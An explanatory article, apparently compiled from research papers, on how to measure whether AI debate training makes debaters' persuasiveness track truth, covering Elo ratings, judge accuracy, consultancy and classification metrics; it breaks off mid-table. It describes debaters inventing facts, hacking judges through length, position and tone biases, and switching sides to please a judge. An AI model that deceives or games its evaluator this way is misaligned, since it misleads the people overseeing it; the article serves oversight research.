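# Measuring whether AI debaters' persuasiveness tracks truth after training

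## Debate training and why its reward is persuasion

AI debate is a method for training AI models on questions that their supervisors cannot settle unaided. Two models argue before a judge, and training rewards the one that the judge finds more convincing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping it would teach models to tell the truth. Because the reward is for convincing the judge, researchers have to measure whether models that grow more persuasive also lead judges to correct verdicts more often and give more accurate answers themselves.

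### Supervising a model that knows more than its judge

Developers of chat assistants rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings or from a second model that imitates those ratings. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once raters can't do this, the same procedure trains a model merely to sound truthful.

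*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) defines scalable oversight as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. A milder version of the problem already exists wherever a reviewer lacks the time or background to check a long piece of work. Debate is one proposed remedy. A flaw that the judge would never have found may be easy to check once someone points it out, and a second copy of the model is a good candidate to do this.

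### The 2018 proposal and its hypothesis

In the debate game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe, two models see a question and each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The models then take turns making brief statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training optimizes each model to win this zero-sum game. Afterwards, the developer can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer directly.

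"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge had not thought of passports but can follow each step of the argument.

The hope that debate training will make models honest depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a model that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and a model training against a copy of itself will get more reward by being honest. The opponent must find the flaw each time, and the judge must recognise it as a flaw; otherwise, training rewards lying.

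Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and one committed to the true label while the other committed to a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels chosen by the debaters, it picked the true label over the false one 88.9% of the time. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, since the judge was easily persuaded that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. This is an early, harmless case of judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

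The players in that experiment searched thousands of simulated games before each move instead of being trained. They therefore played close to optimally, which is the kind of play the hypothesis concerns. The 2018 paper predicts that both debaters will be honest at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Real models only approach this equilibrium. The paper expresses the hope that debaters near it will also be honest, sometimes missing arguments but not deliberately misleading the judge, though it calls this hope "far from a solid argument".

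Later work has kept the same condition. Theorists have designed protocols with guarantees for optimal play, most recently in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged. Training can also converge on bad strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a related game, in which a prover argues and an estimator assigns probabilities, and the models settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. One accuracy figure for one moderately skilled debater is therefore rather weak evidence about the hypothesis, and the trend as debaters get better at winning is much more informative.

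### A reward without the truth in it

Suppose two copies of a model have read a long accident report about a warehouse fire, and the judge has not. They debate whether the fire began in a battery charger or in the building's wiring. According to the report, it began in the charger. Debater A argues for the charger and cites an engineer's finding that its casing melted from the inside. Debater B argues for the wiring, cites two failed electrical inspections, and adds that the casing could have melted once the flames reached it. A replies that the inspections covered a different wing. B answers that the two wings share a circuit, which B has made up. The judge finds this persuasive and assigns a 70% probability to the wiring.

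B receives a reward of 0.7 and A receives 0.3. Training now makes B's arguments more frequent, the invented circuit included.

If the facts were different and the report named the wiring, but the debaters wrote exactly the same words, the judge would read the same transcript and arrive at the same 70%, so the rewards would not change. If J(q, s) is the judge's probability for B's answer, given the question q and the transcript s, then B's reward is J(q, s) and A's is 1 − J(q, s). Neither expression includes the correct answer, which can affect the reward only through the transcript and what the judge can make of it.

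Training runs calculate the reward differently, but all base it on the judge's verdict. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked the judge eight times and used the share of votes as the reward. In a progress update from autumn 2023, Anthropic described rewarding the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers. Anthropic also ran a version in which the judge itself learned from the correct answers, so the reward did contain some information about the truth. Irving and colleagues had warned that training the judge and debaters together is a bad way to test debate, because it presupposes the knowledge that debate is supposed to supply. Keeping the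 judge fixed, as most later experiments do, avoids this problem.

In a section headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", the 2018 paper keeps the debaters in competition and relies on each to expose the other's lies. It rejects the alternative of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has an independent definition of honesty on which to base the reward, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

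Because the reward depends only on the judge's verdicts, a developer can measure persuasiveness, meaning how often a debater gets the judge to decide in its favor, throughout training. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, chose this measure because it needs no answer key. Measuring accuracy does require one, so experimenters choose questions with known answers, withhold the answers from training, and use them to measure accuracy afterwards. The tasks for which anyone would want debate have no answer key. If they did, as Kenton and colleagues note, developers would train on it directly.

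No experiment of this design can check the inference that a link between winning and truth on answerable questions carries over to unanswerable ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) opens with the concern that on hard-to-verify questions models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the early tests used questions with clearly right and wrong answers, and that many real questions are less clear-cut.

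### Judges, opponents and baselines

The basic statistic in debate experiments is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. The judge may be a person or a model weaker than the debaters, and results for one judge may not hold for another. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Most of the model judges showed no comparable gain, and some became less accurate.

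In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself. In cross-play, it debates a different model, or an earlier or later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of the same one. Cross-play can show how persuasive a debater is, but self-play cannot, because two copies that argue each question twice, swapping sides in between, each win half the time on average. Self-play is useful for measuring judge accuracy because both debaters are equally skilled, so a wrong verdict cannot come from one of them being the stronger model overall. Arnesen and colleagues therefore take judge accuracy from self-play and win rates from a tournament between checkpoints.

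Judge accuracy also needs a baseline. Studies can compare debate with the judge answering alone or with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. With human experts and human judges, accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy. Assigning the wrong answer that often makes consultancy rather easy to beat, so some later studies use open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

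To measure a trend, the experimenter must also make debaters more persuasive on purpose. Reinforcement learning is the proper way to do this, but it takes a lot of compute. Best-of-N is a substitute that takes less. It draws N arguments from an unchanged model and keeps the one that a scoring model finds most convincing. When N is 1, the debater is the ordinary model, and as N grows, the scoring model finds its arguments more convincing. But best-of-N only selects among arguments the model would already write. As Arcadia Alignment acknowledges, it cannot show what a model would learn across questions, such as a single rhetorical trick that fools the judge on every question.

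### Assigned sides, and proposer against critic

In debates with assigned sides, the experimenter takes a question with two candidate answers and tells each debater which one to defend. Michael et al., Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. all used this design. It guarantees disagreement and makes comparisons clean, since the same debater can argue both sides of every question. But unlike the original proposal, in which no one has to lie, it rewards a model for making a false answer look true in half of all assignments. Because the debaters never choose an answer, only the judge's verdicts can be scored for accuracy.

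In the proposer–critic format, one model (the proposer) gives its own answer to an open question, another model criticises it, and a judge accepts or rejects the answer. Kenton and colleagues reward the proposer with the share of votes in its favour and the critic with the remainder, so the critic gains as much from getting a correct answer rejected as from getting a wrong one rejected. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic choose whether to agree or disagree with the answer, and they test the format without training on it.

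This format adds a second measure of truth, proposer accuracy, which is the share of the trained model's own answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. Proposer accuracy is arguably the measure that matters to a developer who will deploy the model without debate. It can also change separately from judge accuracy, because the proposer may improve while the critic learns to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

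### Two ways of making the judge weaker

Testing debate requires debaters who exceed the judge in some respect, and in 2018 no models could provide that advantage directly. Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge, so that the debaters would know more than the judge in place of thinking better.

Most of the early language-model experiments created this information gap with *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most readers got the harder half of the questions wrong when they had 45 seconds to skim the text, but readers with unlimited time could answer them. Debate experiments take questions from this half and keep two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters read the story. The stories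 are mostly old science fiction, so prior knowledge helps the judge little. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began within five percentage points of even odds.

Debaters may quote the story because the judge cannot read it and would otherwise have no way to check their claims. In the set-up of Khan and colleagues, a program compares each quotation with the story and marks it verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified ones. This stops debaters from inventing quotations, but they can still misinterpret real ones. In a transcript that Arnesen and colleagues print, the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling, and each bases its case on a line of dialogue and accuses the other of misreading it.

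Another weakness of the information gap is that a debater can help simply by finding the right passage. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Part of the gain on QuALITY may therefore come from retrieval, which has little bearing on whether a judge can follow an argument beyond its own ability.

The alternative is a reasoning gap, where judge and debaters see the same material but the debaters reason about it better. Mathematics and code suit this because a program can check the final answer. Elasky and colleagues pair a debater that solves 62.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles with a judge that solves 12.5%. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the gap opens during training. Their judge solves about 67% of the held-out mathematics problems by itself, and the model being trained starts slightly lower but soon overtakes it. A reasoning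 gap looks closer to what worries people about future systems. However, debate has produced less consistent results in this setting, and a positive finding on QuALITY does not show that debate works for mathematics.

### The order of the measurement

The experimenter measures persuasiveness first, since it needs no answer key. The debaters compete in cross-play, and the experimenter uses the results to compute a rating for each, usually on the Elo scale. The experimenter then measures truth through judge accuracy, proposer accuracy, or both, and checks whether it rises with persuasiveness as the pressure to win increases. Best-of-N is the natural start, followed by training advocates for assigned answers and then by reinforcement learning with a proposer and a critic. A good average can still hide judge hacking on some questions or by one of the players, so the auditor breaks the errors down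 by type and reads transcripts. The last and least certain step is to estimate whether the relation would hold for debaters much stronger than any in the experiment.

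## How to rate a debater's persuasiveness

A persuasiveness rating summarises how often a judge sides with a debater against a particular set of opponents. Computing it requires a pool of debaters, a list of questions with two candidate answers each, and the same judge for every debate.

### From verdicts to ratings

The pool of debaters should cover a wide range of skill. Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four language models. They varied the debaters' skill with best-of-N and critique-and-refinement, where a second model criticises a draft argument and the debater rewrites it. When the aim is to follow one model through training, the pool consists of its checkpoints.

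The debaters then meet in cross-play. In each match, debater 1 defends the first answer to each of N questions and debater 2 defends the second. Debater 1's win rate is

ω₁ = (number of questions on which the judge picks debater 1's answer) / N

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters swap sides and argue every question again. Suppose debater 1 wins 70 of 100 questions on the first pass and 40 after the swap. Its averaged win rate is 110 out of 200, or 55%, so most of its first-pass lead came from the answers it was defending. Debater 1 counts as the more persuasive of the two if its averaged win rate is above 50%.

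A win rate describes only one pairing. To put a whole pool on one scale, experimenters borrow the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If the ratings are E₁ and E₂, then

win probability of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time. A debater with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, rising to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the experimenter sets one debater's rating to zero. Khan and colleagues chose Claude 2.1 without any added optimisation as their zero point.

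Three matches from their tournament, all judged by GPT-4-Turbo, serve as a worked example. The debaters are three versions of Claude 2.1: the plain model, one with critique-and-refinement, and one with best-of-4. Best-of-4 won 59.9% of its debates against the plain model, equivalent to about 349 wins in 582 debates (291 questions argued from both sides). Under the Elo formula, a win rate of ω corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(ω/(1 − ω)), which is 70 points here. The other two matches give gaps of 61 and 31 points.

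These gaps aren't quite consistent. Best-of-4 is 70 points above the plain model based on their direct match, but 92 points above it when calculated through the refined version. The experimenter therefore chooses the ratings that minimize the total squared error between predicted and observed win rates. For these three matches, the best fit is 0 for the plain model, 24 for the refined version and 77 for best-of-4.

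| Match | Observed win rate | Gap from this match alone | Win rate predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 against plain | 59.9% | 70 | 61% |
| Best-of-4 against refined | 58.7% | 61 | 58% |
| Refined against plain | 54.4% | 31 | 53% |

The fit is off by about one percentage point on each result. Using all the matches and all three of their judges, Khan and colleagues get a rating of 79 for the same best-of-4 debater. They refitted the ratings on 1,000 random resamples of the data to get confidence intervals. A different rating system, TrueSkill, gave the same ranking.

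### Which debaters should meet

In a round-robin tournament, every debater meets every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 matches for n debaters. For 20 debaters that is 190 matches, or about 110,000 debates on 291 questions with sides swapped. Khan and colleagues instead used a Swiss-style tournament, which starts by pairing neighbours in a rough ranking. After each round, every winner gets a point, the list is sorted again, and neighbours who have not yet met are paired. The usual number of rounds is log₂ n, rounded up, which is five for 20 debaters. Khan and colleagues stopped after four rounds, or 40 matches and about 23,000 debates, because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round was not worth the expense.

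The drawback is that debaters far apart in skill seldom meet, so the measured gap between the top and bottom of the table depends largely on chains of matches between neighbours, and errors along a chain add up. The starting order also matters when there are few rounds. Khan and colleagues initially ranked every GPT-4-Turbo debater above every Claude debater, and this order turned out to be wrong.

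A round-robin is practical when the pool is small. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four debaters and so only six pairings. When both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, OpenAI's o3 was rated +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. Because every pair debated, the ratings can be checked against the observed win rates. The predicted rates for o3 were 70% against GPT-4o and 76% against Gemini, and the observed rates were 69% and 80%. Large gaps would suggest that a single number per debater is too simple a description of the pool.

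### Progress during training

A debater's self-play win rate stays at 50% however good it becomes, so Arnesen and colleagues ran a round-robin among checkpoints of one model, swapping sides on every question. They converted each checkpoint's Elo rating into its expected win rate against an average member of the pool. This rate rose from 31% at the start of self-play training to 67% for the final checkpoint, or from 139 Elo points below the average to 123 above it. The 262-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 82% for the final checkpoint against the initial one, in line with the 82.5% that the researchers report.

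When the two roles differ, as with a proposer and a critic, the self-play win rate can differ from 50%, but it is hardly more informative. It can stay constant because neither player is learning or because both are learning at the same speed. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later checkpoints.

The full grid of win rates is worth keeping even after the Elo fit, because training can produce a cycle in which each checkpoint beats the one before it but the last loses to the first. Elo can't represent this cycle and would give all the checkpoints similar ratings, which looks the same as no learning.

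### What raises a rating without a better argument

Khan and colleagues found that critique-and-refinement raised a debater's win rate but also made its arguments much longer, so they could not tell whether the added length had persuaded the judge. To find out, they held a Swiss tournament on 291 questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote to targets of 100, 200 or 300 words and GPT-4-Turbo judged. Elo rose with the word count. Longer arguments have room for more quotations, so this doesn't prove that the judge was rewarding padding, but ratings for debaters that write at different lengths aren't comparable.

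The remedy is to enforce a hard length limit rather than only request a length, because Claude sometimes exceeded the requested length by 70 words. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words, rejected arguments outside the range of 70 to 150, and generated three candidates for every argument they needed so that enough would remain. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics with no limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost all prompts. Penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit, set at 150 words or fewer, stopped this, but the limit also leaves a critic less space to explain a subtle error.

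The effect of an answer's position is easier to deal with. Many model judges lean towards answer A or answer B regardless of the arguments. Khan and colleagues had each transcript judged twice, with the answers in opposite positions, and averaged the verdicts. Unlike exchanging the debaters' sides, this doesn't require new debates, provided that the debaters never mention their letter or their opponent's name. Human judges can't judge the same debate a second time without being influenced by the first, so the experimenter has to randomise the order of the answers for them.

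Speaking order is harder to handle, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the speech it answers. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker in nearly all pairings when the debaters took turns. The format also changed the ranking, with GPT-4o last in turn-taking debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash last in simultaneous ones. Human judges may favour the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the truthful side spoke first in the same two for every judge, so some of the difference may come from the stories. Simultaneous speeches avoid the problem. If the debaters take turns,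 each should open half of the debates.

Confident tone and other rhetoric cannot be corrected for as cleanly. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of each debate, sometimes the truthful one and sometimes the false one, to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or anchor the reader on an early claim. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), although none of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. In an otherwise even match, that shift is worth about 60 Elo points, nearly as much as the lead that best-of-4 gave Claude 2.1 over the plain model. The usual effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six model judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly reports that when models debate to evaluate text, agents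 with a more dominant tone or a more structured style pull the others towards plausible but fallacious conclusions.

Swapping sides does not control for tone, because a debater keeps its tone on either side. Experimenters can, however, test whether the judge attends to evidence. Khan and colleagues edited finished transcripts to label one debater's verified quotations "unverified". With their first judge prompt, accuracy was about the same either way, so the judge was ignoring the labels. After they rewrote the prompt, accuracy fell when they relabeled the correct debater's quotations and rose when they relabeled the incorrect debater's. A judge that fails this kind of test will give high ratings to debaters that merely sound confident.

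The last bias is a judge's preference for models like itself. Carro and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that models used as evaluators prefer their own output. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign in their tournament that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly. The effect probably varies between judges, so it is safest to repeat the tournament with judges from several developers and see which parts of the ranking change.

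### A rating belongs to one judge and one pool

Khan and colleagues did this with three judges. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 ranked first or second with every judge, and plain GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked last with all three. Several debaters in between changed rank depending on the judge.

| Debater | Rank with GPT-4-Turbo judging | Rank with Claude 2.1 judging | Rank with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
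| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 with critique | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, critique only | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo also scored and selected the candidate arguments in best-of-N. This favored arguments that suited one judge, and the best-of-N debaters did worse when a different judge read them.

The choice of judge changes the spread of the ratings as well as their order. When GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 debated plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won 77.4% of the verdicts from the GPT-4-Turbo judge and 64.3% from the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge. Those win rates correspond to Elo gaps of 214 and 102 points. A weaker judge tells good arguments from bad less reliably, which pushes all the ratings closer together.

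Human judges can also differ from model judges. Khan and colleagues showed people debates by Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79 by the model judges) and by GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). Given the 139-point gap, Claude would be expected to win 69% of debates between the two, yet they got very similar results with human judges. Experimenters who plan to use human judges should therefore not rely on ratings from a model judge.

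Ratings transfer better between judges when the debaters come from a single training run. Arnesen and colleagues had a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, score their checkpoints. For debaters, its win rates correlated at 0.98 with those from the judge used in training, but for consultants, which had trained without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. A correlation of 0.98 means that win rates followed the same trend under both judges, but the size of that trend could still differ.

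A debater's win rate against the average opponent also depends on the pool, so adding weak early checkpoints raises it even though the debater has not changed. Similarly, o3's rating of 110.7 in the 2025 study does not predict how it would do against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, which Khan and colleagues rated 141, because the two ratings come from different opponents, judges and questions and have different zero points.

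### When debaters argue against their own view

An aggregate rating averages over both sides of every question, so it gives each debater a single skill level. Carro and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's skill depends on which answer it would itself give. They collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145. "Belief" in this study therefore means only a stable answer.

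They then treated each model as two players, one arguing for its own view and one arguing against it, and fitted the ratings again. All four models were rated higher when arguing for their own view, but the size of the gap varied. In the turn-taking debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had nearly identical ratings when each defended its own view. Claude's overall rating was 6.0 and o3's was 107.6, because Claude did much worse when it had to defend the opposite view.

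A rating built on assigned sides combines two abilities: arguing for an answer that the model would give and arguing for one that it would reject. Two models can be equally persuasive when they are sincere and still have ratings 100 points apart. During training, a model's rating can also rise because it is getting better at defending answers it would reject, which is worrying in a method meant to reward honesty. Khan and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem. Their debaters had been through RLHF and sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Concessions lower a debater's Elo rating and make the judge look more accurate, so the researchers tuned their prompts to raise Elo, which removed many of the concessions.

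The judge's own opinion may explain why models seemed more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Swapping sides cancels that opinion out of a model's aggregate rating, but not out of ratings split by belief. In the simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever model defended it. The four debaters also seem to have shared many moral priorities, such as putting the law above a promise. If the judge shared them too, a model defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view as well. The study did not measure the judge's prior opinions, so it can't separate their effect from the effect of the model's belief.

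Another of its results fits the second explanation rather well. Outside the debates, GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model and rated those that went against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If those arguments were no worse, they may have lost because of the judge's opinion. The paper instead suggests that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but leaves open whether this applies to models.

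Letting debaters choose their sides does not solve the problem. When the judge was described as someone likely to disagree with a model's view, the model often switched to the side it expected the judge to prefer, and a side chosen to win is poor evidence of what the model would answer on its own.

Training may change a model's answers, so it is better to ask each checkpoint for its own answers before the tournament, and to report its ratings when arguing for and against those answers beside the aggregate rating. If the questions have known answers, the experimenter can split the same debates again by whether the assigned side was correct. The correct-side advantage is the rating on the correct side minus the rating on the incorrect side.

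## How to score truth in verdicts and in answers

In a debate experiment, "accuracy" can mean judge accuracy in self-play, proposer accuracy, or the correct-side advantage, a gap between two ratings that can serve as a proxy for accuracy.

An experimenter who wants to use the verdicts, for instance as training labels, should report judge accuracy. The correct-side advantage helps explain why judge accuracy changed, because it separates how well a debater defends true answers from how well it defends false ones.

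Proposer accuracy matters most for a model that will work without a debate, but it can miss flawed reasoning. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the program that measured it checked only the final answer, so a model that reached the right number through flawed reasoning counted as correct. The judge also has to rule on the final answer. If it spots a bad step, it still has to work out whether the answer happens to be right, which is often harder.

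### From ratings to judge accuracy

Splitting a debater's matches by assigned side gives it two Elo ratings, Ec for defending correct answers and Ei for defending incorrect ones. The correct-side advantage is Ec − Ei. Kenton and colleagues (2024) split five debaters into ten players this way.

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the debater, so the debate is a match between a player rated Ec and a player rated Ei. The judge's verdict is right exactly when the copy defending the correct answer wins. Judge accuracy is therefore the Elo formula's win probability for that copy:

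self-play accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ec − Ei)/400))

This formula does not include the aggregate rating. Suppose, using invented figures, that a debater starts with a rating of 60 on the correct side and −40 on the incorrect side, and a developer trains it in two separate runs. The aggregate rating is roughly the average of the two side ratings.

| Debater | Correct-side rating (Ec) | Incorrect-side rating (Ei) | Aggregate rating | Correct-side advantage | Self-play accuracy |
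|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | −40 | 10 | 100 | 64% |
| After run 1 | 260 | 60 | 160 | 200 | 76% |
| After run 2 | 260 | 160 | 210 | 100 | 64% |

Run 2 produces the most persuasive debater. It would win about 56% of its debates against the debater from run 1, so a developer without an answer key would choose it. But the judge is no more accurate with this debater than with the untrained one, because run 2 improved the defence of true and false answers equally.

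Persuasiveness tracks truth only if the gap between Ec and Ei widens as both rise, which the Elo model does not guarantee. If training adds a points to Ec and b points to Ei, the aggregate rating rises by about (a + b)/2 and the advantage changes by a − b, and these two changes can take any combination of values. The debate proposal depends on a exceeding b, which is an empirical question.

Judge accuracy also rises by less and less as the truthful side's advantage grows. It is 50% with no advantage, 64% at 100 points, 76% at 200, 85% at 300 and 91% at 400. A skill–accuracy curve can therefore flatten while the advantage is still growing at a constant rate. Plotting the advantage next to the accuracy shows whether this happened.

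### Where the identity breaks down

The formula assumes that one number per side describes a debater's strength against every opponent. Self-play accuracy can differ from the prediction if the Elo fit is poor, for instance because a model is unusually good at rebutting its own style of argument. The usual tournament does not test this, because no debater faces a copy of itself.

The questions used for ratings and for self-play may also differ. Khan and colleagues computed ratings on 291 questions and measured self-play accuracy on 400 others. Using fresh questions is good practice because it shows that the relation generalises, but if the new questions are easier, accuracy will be higher than the ratings imply. When measured accuracy differs from the prediction, the experimenter can run self-play on the rating questions too. If the prediction holds there, the difference comes from the questions,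 not the Elo fit.

Differences in the scaling constant can also cause errors. In their 2024 ratings, Kenton and colleagues divide the rating difference by 500, while Khan and colleagues divide it by 400. A 100-point advantage means 61% accuracy on the first scale and 64% on the second, so advantages from different papers need to be converted to a common scale before they are compared.

Because of the identity, a plot of judge accuracy against the correct-side advantage mostly checks the Elo fit. A plot with aggregate rating on the horizontal axis is more informative because the algebra does not force that relation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that every debater had a positive advantage but that, unlike in the earlier work, the advantage did not clearly grow with aggregate rating.

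The advantage can also widen because the debater on the incorrect side concedes. When Khan and colleagues gave that debater its own prompt with tips on deception, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater then admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. Ei had fallen, but Ec had not risen. If a model conceded every time it had the wrong side, judges would be 100% accurate, but this would not show whether they can detect a determined liar. Ec and Ei are therefore worth reporting separately, along with how often debaters concede.

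### The arithmetic of consultancy

In consultancy there is no opponent, so the consultant's win rate is simply how often the judge accepts its answer. Let wc be its win rate when it defends the correct answer and wi its win rate when it defends the incorrect one, with each assignment making up half of the cases. Then

win rate = (wc + wi) / 2

The judge is right when it accepts a correct consultant or rejects an incorrect one, so

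accuracy = (wc + 1 − wi) / 2

Suppose a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, winning 90% of those cases and 50% of the others. Its overall win rate and the judge's accuracy are both 70%. If optimisation raises the two win rates to 95% and 75%, the overall win rate rises to 85% but the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. If the consultant always wins, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%, however much the consultant knows.

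The limit takes effect well before that point. Since wc cannot exceed 100%, a consultant with a win rate W above 50% must have a wi of at least 2W − 1, so accuracy can be at most 1.5 − W. At a win rate of 75%, accuracy can be at most 75%, and at 90% it can be at most 60%.

In consultancy, Khan and colleagues' model judges reached 54% accuracy, so they accepted correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. Their human judges reached 78%, which corresponds to a difference of 56 points. Random assignment gave some human judges more correct consultants than others, so the researchers computed accuracy separately for correct and incorrect consultants and averaged the two. Otherwise, a trusting judge assigned mostly correct consultants would have appeared good at telling them from incorrect ones.

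Debate has no such limit. A debater's self-play win rate is always 50%, so researchers put its win rate against other debaters, or its Elo rating, on the horizontal axis. A debater could win every match against a weak reference opponent and still produce any level of accuracy when it debates a copy of itself. When Khan and colleagues show the two protocols side by side, the horizontal axis is the judge's agreement rate for consultancy and the win rate against plain Claude 2.1 for debate. A 70% on one axis is therefore not comparable to a 70% on the other, and neither the difference between the curves' slopes nor the point where they would cross means much.

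Their fitted line for consultancy also includes an extra point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy. The point is correct by arithmetic, but no consultant produced it, and it pulls the line downwards. Some of the decline in such a plot is therefore guaranteed by arithmetic. At moderate win rates, though, accuracy doesn't have to decline. If a consultant's win rate rises from 60% to 80% when it argues for the correct answer and stays at 40% when it argues for the incorrect one, the consultant becomes more persuasive and the judge becomes more accurate.

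The experimenter can compare protocols more fairly by using an axis they share, such as N in best-of-N or the number of training steps, and keeping the models, judge and questions the same. This shows how the same amount of optimisation affects accuracy under each protocol.

### When most answers are correct

When sides are assigned, a judge that ignores the arguments scores 50%, but this no longer holds when a model chooses its own answer. In Kenton and colleagues (2024), consultants that were free to choose picked the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so a judge could have scored 88% by always agreeing. The researchers therefore split judge accuracy by whether the consultant was right, and found that judges did well with correct consultants and badly with incorrect ones.

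The same problem arises with a proposer and a critic. Suppose a proposer gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones is right 80 times out of 100, and so is a judge that accepts everything.

Two statistics separate these judges, and both start from four counts. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge accepts and false positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects and false negatives (FN) are correct answers that it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

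MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the selective judge, the numerator is 70 × 10 − 10 × 10 = 600 and the denominator is √(80 × 80 × 20 × 20) = 1,600, which gives 0.375. For the judge that accepts everything, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the MCC is 0 by convention.

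Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts, so the rarer type counts as much as the common one. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one. The F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts is calculated the same way from rejected and incorrect answers.

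| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC | Macro-F1 |
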